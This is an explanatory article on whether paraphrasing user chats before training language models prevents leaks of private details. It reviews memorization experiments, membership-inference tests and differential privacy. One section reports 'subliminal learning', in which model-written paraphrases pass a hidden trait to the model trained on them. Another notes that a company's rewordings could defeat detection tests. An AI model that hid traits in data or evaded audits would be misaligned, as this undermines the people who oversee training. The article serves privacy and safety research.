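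Allen-Zhu and Li advised developers to rewrite their training text with a small model, "particularly for rare but critical data", so that the model trained on it could use what it had memorized. A privacy engineer would draw the opposite lesson, since Dana's valve is that kind of data.

The set-up was artificial. The models were trained only on biographies, which they went through hundreds of times, and the smallest had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what a commercial model has. The accuracies therefore don't carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the explanation probably does, because it depends only on how prediction works.

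### Developers reword text in order to teach it

Developers now commonly rephrase training data to teach models more. In Maini, Seto and colleagues' *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an existing model reworded web pages in set styles, such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format, and a new model trained on a mixture of the originals and the rewordings. The new model's gains came partly from the variety of styles and partly from cleaner text.

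By July 2026, *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German-language model, had described the method as standard practice. Its developers took about 84 billion tokens of web text they judged to have little educational value and had a model rewrite them as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on better originals. The rewritten text was about an eighth shorter, and the developers think the rewriter dropped repetition, small talk and uninstructive passages. The paraphrase of Dana's message likewise dropped the greeting but kept the detail about the valve.

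*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different instructions, rewriting models and source texts, and used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. *RePro* (2025) trained a rewriting model to recycle web pages faithfully. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) rewarded its rewriter first for staying close to the source, then also for producing text that would help the next model improve, which led to rewrites with more facts. According to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), larger models gain more from rephrased text than smaller ones.

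These projects aren't evidence of leaks, because none of them used private chats and they measured general ability rather than whether a model could state one rare fact. But they do undercut the idea that rewording inherently protects privacy. Their developers consider a rewriter good if it loses as little of the content as possible, so a company that applied one of these tools to user chats would be using a tool built to pass on what the users wrote.

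### Tests with private details

Wei and colleagues come closest to testing this in a model built the usual way. They trained two models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. They had added made-up biographies to the text, with details such as a birthday, an email address and an occupation. Some biographies appeared once and others up to 256 times. For a second pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased each copy of a biography differently, and a program checked that every detail survived.

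Paraphrasing gave people some protection from an attacker who already knew a lot about them. Given a list of possible answers and everything about a person except one fact, the larger model picked the right answer 100% of the time after training on exact copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. But when the attacker knew only the person's name and the level of repetition was high, the larger model chose the right answer more often after training on paraphrases than on exact copies, as Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation predicts. The smaller model couldn't produce the facts when it had to write them out instead of choosing from a list. So the harm from paraphrasing depended on the size of the model, the number of copies and the form of the question.

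Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, fine-tuned finished models (trained them further) on 5,000 synthetic medical records plus records of 100 of their planted patients. Some of these patients appeared once and others up to 64 times. The table shows how often the trained model, given a planted patient's original record up to the medicine, ranked the right name above 6,300 similar made-up names.

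| Training data | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Records masked with OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 87% | 68% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-5.5, told to replace rare details | 5% | 1% |
| Paraphrases by Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7% |
| Paraphrases by Qwen3.5-4B, told to replace rare details | 24% | 6% |

Masking did almost nothing, because the secret was a medicine, which the filter isn't built to find. Paraphrasing helped a great deal, even though the paraphrases usually kept both the patient's name and the medicine. That result counts only partly in paraphrasing's favor, because the test prompt was the original record, which a model trained on paraphrases had never seen. A test of recitation favors paraphrasing in the same way. The researchers' question test avoids that problem. Results from the two tests had correlations of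 about 0.85 across all the methods, but among the methods that leaked most, the correlation fell to 0.39 for one model and 0.05 for the other. A company that checked only for recitation could misjudge how much its model would reveal when asked a question.

The instruction to replace rare details worked best with a strong rewriter. GPT-5.5 turned Mabsartinib into imatinib, a real cancer drug, and gave the patient a new name, birth date and address. When it missed a detail, that detail could leak like any other. At two levels of repetition, nearly all of the leakage came from a single planted patient whose medicine had not been replaced, so the average leakage understates the risk to that patient.

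Replacing details also makes the text false. In one record, GPT-5.5 changed a history of heart bypass surgery to a history of a less invasive procedure. That mattered little here because Zhao and colleagues measured usefulness by how well the model predicted other records of the same kind, and a plausible patient works as well as a real one for that. But an invented substitute for Dana's valve might not work, and a model trained on it would learn bad engineering.

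Zhao and colleagues also compared training on five different rewrites of each record, once each, with training on one rewrite five times. The results were nearly the same for both privacy and usefulness, although on Allen-Zhu and Li's account the models should have learned the facts better from five versions. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues began with models already trained on a large part of the web. That text includes facts about many people in many wordings, so the models may already have been able to link a fact to a name, and extra variety would add less. If so, a commercial model could learn from a single paraphrase of Dana's message, and making only one wouldn't be much of a safeguard.

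### Near-copies add up

Repetition matters in nearly all of these experiments, so a company might remove duplicates before training. But people who work on something in a chatbot usually paste slightly different drafts and rarely paste the same text twice.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether a model treats near-copies as separate texts. They wrote 100 sequences of 100 tokens and planted each in a book ten times, changing some tokens in every copy but one. After fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, they measured how well they could tell planted sequences from similar ones the model had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

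| Planted in the book | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 of 100 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 of 100 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Common deduplication tools look for identical runs of 50 tokens or more, so changing a few well-spaced tokens is enough to evade them. Memorization was also stronger when the replacement words fit the context than when the researchers chose them at random. This suggests that paraphrasing may not prevent memorization, since a paraphrase's words always fit the context. In a later version of the work, near-copies with a tenth of their text changed kept 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026).

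These near-copies kept most of their words in place, while a thorough paraphrase also changes the order, so the percentages probably overstate how much paraphrases of the same draft would add to each other. Wei and colleagues' paraphrased biographies show that some of the effect remains. Drafts like Buckmaster and Alpöge's in Codex repeat the same idea many times in slightly different form.

### What a paraphrase can carry that no reader would see

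A paraphrase can also pass on something that isn't in its meaning. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on the numbers, then picked owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had filtered out any references to owls.

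*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a test of whether paraphrases can pass on a model's preference for an animal. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then had it reword 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model removed unfaithful paraphrases. GPT-4.1 nano models trained on the rest named dolphins 19 points more often than models trained on ordinary paraphrases, and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was only 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was too uncertain to count. The effect for dolphins was nearly as strong when the sentences insulted dolphins.

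Others have since looked for the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the same kind of result in Llama-3.1-8B, using paraphrases and a liking for tigers, and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the student model learns from the teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, the effect may matter less to companies that train whole models.

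In these experiments, the paraphrases passed on a trait of the model that wrote them, not information about the person whose text it reworded. The link to privacy is indirect. Suppose a company trained its rewriter on raw chats to help it handle them better, then said that its next chatbot had seen only paraphrases. Someone reading the paraphrases might not detect everything that passed from the rewriter to the chatbot. But a liking for dolphins is very simple, and none of these experiments tried to transmit a fact. They give no evidence that a mechanism as specific as Dana's valve could pass through paraphrases about microscopes.

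### One chat in a very large model

Most of the results so far depend on small models or many repetitions, and a typical chat appears once. Wei and colleagues found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole training set. A password that appears once in a small collection is easier to recover than the same password in a large one. When they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, nearly every kind of memorization grew more slowly with repetition. Even with direct access to a one-billion-parameter model's predictions, they did barely better than chance at telling whether the larger training set had included a given biography once. Commercial models train on far more text. Llama 3, from 2024, used about 15 trillion tokens.

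How much a model retains also depends on when in training it sees the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted the biographies and other test texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it retained more than if they had spread them throughout.

Chats are at greater risk than web pages here because companies tend to use them late in training, in much smaller sets, to teach a nearly finished model how to respond. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning resembles this. One of their models wrote out a medicine from a single original record 16% of the time after training on it twice. The other did so about once in 37,000 tries. With GPT-5.5's paraphrases, the chance was at most about one in 1,000 at any level of repetition. It isn't obvious which of the two models a commercial chatbot would resemble, because a larger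 model memorizes from fewer repetitions but a larger training set makes memorization less likely.

A fact that nobody can extract today may also become easier to extract later. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) trained models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on harmless factual questions and found that this made it easier to extract real email addresses the models had already memorized. The models never produced any address from a control list that was absent from their training data, which indicates that they were recalling addresses rather than guessing them. The addresses came from the Enron corpus, a famous public collection of company emails, so the finding may not hold for a private detail that appeared only once. Still, a company can't test for leaks once and assume the result will stay the same.

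There is good evidence that the largest commercial models retain text that appears many times, such as news articles. *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, a campaigning blog post, describes fine-tuning that made leading models reproduce much more of copyrighted books than earlier tests had. There is no comparable evidence that one of these models has revealed a private fact from a paraphrased chat, but none of the experiments here tested this at that scale. The largest model they trained on paraphrased private details was gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters.

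The answer differs for Dana's diagnosis and the valve. Wei and colleagues left the names in their paraphrases, as did Zhao and colleagues in their plain paraphrases, so the models could link each fact to a name. If a company masked Dana's name first, it would remove that link, and a stranger who asked the model what illness Dana Whitlock has would probably get nothing from her chat. Someone could still ask about a pediatric nurse in a town of 4,000, but they would already need to know a good deal about her, and the model would need to have retained a message it was probably trained on only once or twice.

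A model could reveal Dana's valve design without her name, because it would associate the design with the problem it solves. An engineer might describe that problem by asking how to stop free flow when a line comes loose. If Dana described the valve once, the model would most likely answer from textbooks and patents. If she spent months refining it with the chatbot, the training data could contain dozens of near-copies, and a company that liked them as examples of good engineering might add its own rewordings. The engineer would then be more likely to get her silicone flap, and masking her name would not reduce that chance.

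## Can anyone detect that paraphrased data was used for training?

Even if nobody ever gets a chatbot to describe her silicone flap, Dana may want to know whether the company trained on her message. Failing to extract the message doesn't rule that out, because a model can train on a text and be unable to reproduce any of it. Researchers instead use membership inference, a statistical test that estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from how the model handles it.

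These tests are close to useless for detecting one chat in a very large model's training data, even if the company trained on the user's exact words. They work much better on a model fine-tuned intensively on a small collection of texts. Paraphrasing the collection first makes most of the tests far weaker, though the best one can still detect most of the texts.

### How a membership test works

Because training makes a text easier to predict, testers start from the model's loss on it, which for a text of T tokens is

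loss = −(1/T) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it).

A low loss means that the model gave high probabilities to the words that came next. A low loss alone proves little, because "Thank you for your help" is easy for any model to predict, while Dana's typos and rare disease are hard. The tester needs to know what the loss would have been if the company had not used the text.

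Carlini and colleagues introduced a likelihood-ratio test in 2022 for whether a model trained on a particular text. To test for Dana's message, the tester trains many models in the same way, half with the message and half without, and records each model's loss on it. Suppose the losses cluster around 3.1 in the models that trained on the message and around 3.6 in the others, and the company's model has a loss of 3.2. If losses near 3.2 are 20 times as common in the first group as in the second, the likelihood ratio is 20. The tester flags every text whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

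Only a company could afford to do this with a commercial model. A cheaper version compares the model's loss on the text with the loss of one public model that can't have trained on it.

Three numbers describe how good such a test is. The true-positive rate is the share of used texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. The AUC is the chance that a random used text scores higher than a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC can be misleading, because a test may do a little better than chance on most texts without reliably identifying any of them. Accusing a company requires a test that flags a fair share of used texts and almost no unused ones.

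### What a flag is worth

Suppose 100,000 users each test one message, and the company trained on 1% of those messages. The test has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 50 of the 1,000 messages that the company used and 99 of the 99,000 that it didn't, so a flagged message is about 34% likely (50 of 149) to have been in the training data. With a false-positive rate of 1%, that likelihood would be below 5%.

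The lack of a flag is even weaker evidence. The test misses 950 of the used messages, so an unflagged message still has a 0.95% chance of having been used, compared with 1% before the test.

How much a user learns from the test therefore depends heavily on what she knew beforehand. If Dana had left training switched on and had reason to think the company used 90% of such chats, a flag would raise her estimate to 99.8%, and no flag would leave it at 89.5%. The test would add little to what she already knew from her account setting. It would matter most to someone who had opted out and suspected that the company used the chat anyway, but that user would start from a low probability that it had.

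### Weak on large models, strong on fine-tuned ones

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports a test on two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose developers published all their training data, so the copies of each sentence can be counted. A model's loss on a sentence gave a usable sign that the sentence was in the training data only when it appeared more than 1,000 times. By this measure, a chat that a company included once in its main training data would be undetectable, with or without paraphrasing.

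Some tests seem to do better on large models, but the way researchers build the comparison can explain much of that. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only a chatbot's written answers, so it suits commercial models, which seldom reveal the probabilities that other tests use. The test gives the model the first half of a text, asks for 50 or 100 continuations, and measures how many runs of words each one shares with the real second half. The test had an AUC of 0.84 on GPT-4 when the used texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the unused ones were articles from after March 2024.

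But old and new articles differ in subject as well as in whether the model trained on them. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and from 0.83 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, since a new version repeats much of the old one. Still, a user can't assume that the higher figure would apply to a private message. The same caution applies to one test in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), which compared papers from up to April 2023 with papers from after 2025.

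Results differ for fine-tuning, which is closer to how companies use chats late in training. Hallinan and colleagues' test scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on TÜLU, a family of models fine-tuned on a public mixture of instructions and answers. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) got much stronger results with EZ-MIA, a test that requires access to the model's probabilities and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

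EZ-MIA uses only the places where the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. After "pinches a", for instance, a model might predict "tube" when Dana wrote "silicone". If fine-tuning included her message, "silicone" will often have become more probable than it was in the earlier copy, though still less probable than "tube". The test divides the sum of all such increases by the sum of all the decreases. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, EZ-MIA detected 66% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA detected 14%.

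The method of fine-tuning mattered even more than the choice of test. On a set of news articles, EZ-MIA identified 83% of the training passages when the researchers adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters, but 1.5% when they trained only a LoRA add-on. For the larger Llama 2, the figures were 99% and 17.6%. An outsider who doesn't know how a company trained its model therefore can't tell what score to expect.

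### The same tests after paraphrasing

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, asked what happens if the developer rewords the texts before training. They considered a copyright dispute in which a prosecutor holds the original text, a developer may have paraphrased it, and a judge can't see the training data. Dana would be in the prosecutor's position, because she has her own message but can't see what the company made from it.

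The researchers took texts from five collections: arXiv papers, medical abstracts, Wikipedia, general web pages and Hacker News threads. A language model split each document into prose and structure, such as headers, citations and code. It kept the structure word for word and paraphrased the prose, in up to three attempts. Their program kept the attempt that best preserved the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. In a stricter version, they also removed the structure, names, numbers and dates.

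They made the paraphrases with three different models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast), then trained Llama-3.2-3B on each set for three passes, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all its parameters. They then ran eight membership tests, using the original texts as queries. A control that looked only at the words in a text, without using the model, scored about 0.5, so the used and unused texts didn't have obvious differences like those that appear when one set is older.

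The table shows the share of texts used for training that the tests detected at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over the five collections. The strongest test compared the model with a public one, OpenLLaMA-7B.

| Llama-3.2-3B trained on | LoRA, average of eight tests | LoRA, strongest test | All parameters, average of eight tests | All parameters, strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 5% | 17% | 95% | 100% |
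| Paraphrases | 2% | 6% | 32% | 86% |
| Paraphrases without structure, names, numbers and dates | 1% | 2% | 9% | 38% |

With LoRA, paraphrasing brought the tests close to random guessing. When the researchers adjusted all the parameters, paraphrasing cut the average test's power by two thirds, but the strongest test still caught 86% of the texts. Some of those detections may come from headers and citations that the paraphraser copied, which would explain part of the fall to 38% in the stricter version. Removing names, numbers and dates from the original texts without rewording them barely affected the strongest test, which still caught 99%.

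Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests can't serve as evidence on their own, because a judge must fix a threshold in advance and paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable. This objection is fair even for the 86%, because the researchers knew which texts were unused and could use them to set the threshold. Dana doesn't have a list of unused texts for a commercial chatbot. But the eight tests were not the strongest available. They did not include EZ-MIA, and all of them queried the model with the original wording. Ertan and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could write several paraphrases of the disputed text and combine their scores, which might recover some of the signal.

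They also argue that the model keeps the content while the trace of it disappears, because its "underlying semantic representations remain stable". Their evidence is indirect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognizable concepts, to compare the features that the original and the paraphrase activated in another model, Gemma 2B. The average similarity was 0.67 out of 1, which shows that the texts have related meanings but doesn't measure what the fine-tuned Llama retained.

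They asked the models 325 questions about each collection and had three other models grade the answers out of 100. The average was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing did not lower the scores. But training on the originals added less than two points, which suggests that the questions mostly tested what Llama already knew. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented people are better evidence that a model can learn facts from paraphrases.

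### When is a reworded text the same text?

A membership test checks whether a particular text was in the training data. If a company trained only on a rewording of Dana's message, it is unclear whether her message counts as being in the data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained on "Harry Potter drew his wand" and a tester who asks about "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter". Some researchers have proposed counting a text as a member if the training data contains anything close enough to it. That definition is a better fit than exact matching for a promise not to use someone's data.

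Existing tests don't measure closeness of meaning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. They trained 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, with and without particular articles. They then set a likelihood-ratio test to a 1% false positive rate in the usual way, using models that had trained on neither the article nor any version of it. When a model had trained on another version but not on the article, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. For articles with no other versions, the test worked normally.

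Even a few unused texts with near-copies in the training data can ruin a test. If one in ten has a near-copy, the overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. When a standard tool was used to remove near-copies, the ones it missed still caused false flags more than 90% of the time. When the threshold was raised to allow for near-copies, the test caught none of the articles that had appeared only in their exact form.

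When Liu and colleagues replaced the other versions with paraphrases that kept the meaning but shared almost no wording, a loss-based test flagged 10% of the articles at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. The same kind of test had flagged 88% with the natural versions. So after this light training, someone who held the original could barely detect the paraphrases. In a separate experiment that trained GPT-2 for several passes through the data, a test could tell whether a model had trained on paraphrases with an AUC of 0.89. As in Ertan and colleagues' experiment, how well paraphrasing hides the use of the data depends on how intensively the company trains.

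These results mean that a user's test can be wrong in either direction. If Dana publishes an article about her valve, a later model may train on the article, and a test of her chat could come back positive though the company never used the chat. Buckmaster and Alpöge would have the same problem if they tested a later model on their Codex drafts, because their published proof resembles the drafts. If the company did use Dana's chat but paraphrased it, the test may come back negative. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report only that a model trained on something similar, unless they can rule out near-copies. For proof about a particular text, they recommend turning to records such as access logs.

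Even if paraphrases count as members, someone who tampers with the training data can fool the tests. Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on 100,000 background texts and 500 test texts. In one set-up, a text counted as a member if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.9 to that of a training text, which is close to what "paraphrase" means. They then replaced some of the training texts with ones altered to mislead the test, without changing which test texts counted as members. The best test's AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.28, so members now tended to score lower than non-members. They also proved that when an attacker can find good substitutes, a test that works better on untouched data is easier to make score members lower than non-members.

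Mangaokar and colleagues imagine an outsider who plants misleading text on the web, for instance an author who wants grounds for a lawsuit. But a company that writes its own paraphrases would be better placed than any outsider to choose wordings that a test won't catch. It could do this unintentionally, because a rewriter built to avoid repeating users' phrases would already favor such wordings, as Ertan and colleagues' program did.

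### Tests that see only the synthetic text

In the tests so far, the tester could query the model. A company might instead train a model on private chats, have it write synthetic ones, and share only those with a partner or use them to train its next chatbot. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Canary's Echo* whether someone who sees only the synthetic text can tell which private texts the model was trained on.

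The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. The model then wrote as many synthetic records as there were originals. The simulated attacker scored a private text in two ways. In the first, the attacker counted the short word sequences in the synthetic records, built a simple prediction model from the counts, and calculated how probable the private text was under that model. In the second, the attacker found the synthetic records most similar to the private text and averaged their similarity. In both cases, the attacker compared the score with scores from synthetic data written by other, similar models.

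These tests reached an AUC of 0.71 on the film reviews and 0.66 on the news articles, so the synthetic text carried traces of the originals. But at that level, the tests could rarely show with confidence that a particular person's text was used.

To measure the leakage more precisely, Meeus and colleagues planted canaries, as Zhao and colleagues did with their invented medicines. A coin flip decided whether each canary went into the data. The researchers therefore knew which canaries were included and could count how often the tests were right, which nobody can do with a real user's chat.

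Canaries usually consist of strange text, such as random words, because a model has to memorize an unpredictable sequence to predict it better. Such canaries work when the tester can question the model directly but fail when the tester sees only synthetic text, since a model won't write memorized nonsense when asked for a film review. Meeus and colleagues found that stranger canaries left less trace in the synthetic records.

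They solved this by joining an ordinary opening to a strange ending. A canary might begin "A warm, funny film that" and continue with words no reviewer would choose. When the model writes synthetic reviews, it sometimes produces that opening. Because it has memorized the canary, it is then more likely to continue with part of the odd ending. These canaries were easier to detect than wholly ordinary or wholly strange ones that were equally unpredictable overall. Even so, a canary had to appear about eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable from synthetic text as from the model itself.

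That factor of eight means that someone who receives only synthetic text learns less about the people behind it, which is good for privacy. It also means that a tester who sees only synthetic text is more likely to miss that a company used someone's data.

A user could in principle plant a marker too. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) describes a paraphrase-based watermark that was still measurable after a model had trained on 5 billion tokens. But Dana would have had to add the watermark before sending her message, and it would have to survive the company's rewording.

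### When a test finds nothing

Researchers who rewrite data for privacy often count a failed membership test as a success. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to delete or blur private facts, then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its rewrites. A membership test on the fine-tuned model did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51. For a model fine-tuned on rewrites by people, the AUC was 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 15% of the texts rewritten by people and 1% of those rewritten by the small model.

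Yet the judges in the earlier comparison had found that people hid the private facts better than the small model did. So the rewrites that revealed less about the person were easier to detect in training. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people kept more of the harmless content. Their comparison includes no score for a model trained on the original sentences, so it doesn't show how much either kind of rewriting helped.

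A membership test measures whether training on a text left a trace, but that trace may come from parts nobody cares about. The test could also miss a faithful paraphrase of Dana's message that still taught the model how her valve closes.

A test can find nothing because of a mistake in the testing. SOFT, an earlier defense by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the training texts that leave the strongest traces with paraphrases. When Ertan and colleagues ran its published code, the tests did no better than guessing. They found that the code saved only part of the fine-tuned model, then tested the original model, which had never been trained on the texts. After they corrected the errors, SOFT still reduced detection, but by less than their own paraphrases did. They also couldn't reproduce SOFT's published baseline with the faulty code, so the published figures may have come from another version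 of the code.

Test results are therefore weak evidence, whether a company cites a negative one to show that it didn't use someone's data or a user cites a positive one to show that it did. Buckmaster couldn't run any of these tests on the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof because OpenAI hadn't released the model. Documents may matter more in practice. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case over training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions about what it had used, with no technical analysis of the model.

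Meeus and colleagues point out that a test provides only a lower bound on the risk of leakage. If an attack recovers something, at least that much leaks, but if it fails, a better attack might succeed. Only a mathematical guarantee about how the company produced the text can give an upper bound that holds against every attack.

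## Can rewritten data be made provably private?

A company can turn its users' messages into new text with a mathematical limit, called differential privacy, on how much that text reveals about any one message. Faithfully paraphrasing the messages one at a time can't meet this limit, which applies to the procedure that produces the text. To meet it, the procedure must draw on many people's messages at once and add random noise, which removes most of what only one person wrote.

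### The definition

Suppose a company has two copies of a collection of chats, identical except that D contains Dana's message and D′ doesn't. It runs the same procedure, M, on one of them. M involves some randomness, so it can give different outputs from the same data. It is differentially private if, for every pair of collections that differ in one message and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

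Adding one message can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance, δ. The same limit applies to removing a message. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε and δ were both zero, the output would not depend on the messages at all.

An ordinary paraphrase fails this test. Let S be the set of outputs that mention a pump door pinching a silicone flap shut. If the company paraphrases each message faithfully, the probability of S is close to 1 if the collection includes Dana's message and close to 0 if it doesn't. Varying the wording at random doesn't help, because every faithful wording mentions the pinched flap. The inequality could hold only with an enormous ε or a δ close to 1, and either would allow almost any leak.

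If the company instead required the guarantee for each person's rewritten text separately, the rewriter would have to be almost as likely to produce Dana's paraphrase from a stranger's request for a soup recipe as from Dana's own text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey written mostly by Google researchers, makes the same point about synthetic data generated separately for each user. With a per-user guarantee, one user's synthetic data must look like any other's, which defeats the purpose of making it.

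δ has to be tiny. A procedure that picked one message at random from n and published it word for word would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend a δ below 1/n, such as 1/n^1.1, which for a million messages is about one in four million.

The guarantee also still holds after later processing. Once the company has produced text this way, it can edit the text, show it to contractors or train any number of models on it without weakening the limit, as long as nobody goes back to the original messages.

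### What the limit means for an attacker

The definition also caps every membership test. Let S be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to flag Dana's message. The probability of S is the test's true-positive rate if the company used her message and its false-positive rate if it didn't, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

This holds for any test, including future ones, even if the attacker knows every other message in the collection. The table gives the highest true-positive rate the formula allows, ignoring δ, which is tiny.

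| ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 | No useful limit | 40% | 4% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 30% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The same arithmetic limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the company used Dana's message could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, but to as much as 97% if ε is 8.

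Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε of up to 1 strong and up to 10 reasonable, and they consider the formal guarantee vacuous above that. "Reasonable" seems generous for the upper end of that range, since they concede that ε = 10 is formally almost vacuous. They argue that the formula describes the worst case, in which an attacker can see every intermediate version of a model, while a real attacker might see only some finished text. They recommend that companies also attack their own systems to measure how much leaks. Only an audit can show whether a company applied the ε it announced.

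### Training a generator with noise

A company can produce private text by fine-tuning a language model on the real messages under differential privacy and then having it write new ones. Ponomareva and colleagues find that this gives the best text when the company has at least tens of thousands of messages and enough computing power.

In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust the model to make that example more probable. An unusual message like Dana's can produce a large gradient and change the model a lot. Private training first shrinks any individual gradient whose size exceeds a fixed cap. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the cap before adjusting the model. The cap limits how much one message can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution. Each step weakens the guarantee, so an accounting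 program tracks the total ε.

If thousands of nurses ask for help with writing, the generator will learn to produce similar requests. It is very unlikely to learn how Dana's flap works, because the noise hides a detail that comes from only one message. Private training is slow and needs much larger batches of examples so that the common patterns stand out from the noise.

The guarantee covers only the messages in the private training run, not anything the generator learned earlier. If a company starts from a model already trained on raw chats, the generator could still leak those chats.

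### Choosing candidates by noisy votes

Private Evolution avoids training on the messages. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted the method from images to text. A language model first writes candidate texts without seeing any private data. Software then finds the candidate closest in meaning to each private message and gives that candidate one vote. For example, with two private restaurant reviews and two candidates, if both reviews are closest to "A great spot for pizza", it gets two votes and the other candidate gets none. The software adds random noise to the vote counts and keeps the candidates with the most votes. The model then writes variations on them for the next round. Each round should bring the synthetic set closer to the private one, as *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes.

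In Private Evolution, the model paraphrases its own candidates, never the users' messages. Dana's message might add one vote to a candidate in which a nurse asks for help describing a device. The noise hides that vote, and the flap could appear only if the model generated it independently.

Private Evolution can work with fewer than 1,000 messages and with an ε below 1, where private training gives poor results. But someone has to write the opening prompts without reading the private messages, and the model can't produce kinds of text it doesn't already know. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model that has never trained on legal writing.

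Another method, described in *Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025), is closer to paraphrasing. It puts one private example into each of many prompts that run in parallel. It then combines the predictions for the next token, with enough randomness that no single example has much influence, and adds the chosen token to every prompt. The model reads real messages, but no sentence depends on only one of them. Each token uses up some of the privacy guarantee, so the method yields little text. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that at ε = 10, about 1,000 private examples yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each. Bie and Syed generated thousands of examples by counting the randomness that models already use to pick the next token toward the guarantee, but a classifier trained on their text was less accurate than one trained on text from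 a privately trained generator.

The methods are still improving. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) adds the noise to numerical representations of the private texts' meaning, then steers a model to write new text that matches the noisy representations. On two datasets, this method did better than both Private Evolution and private training.

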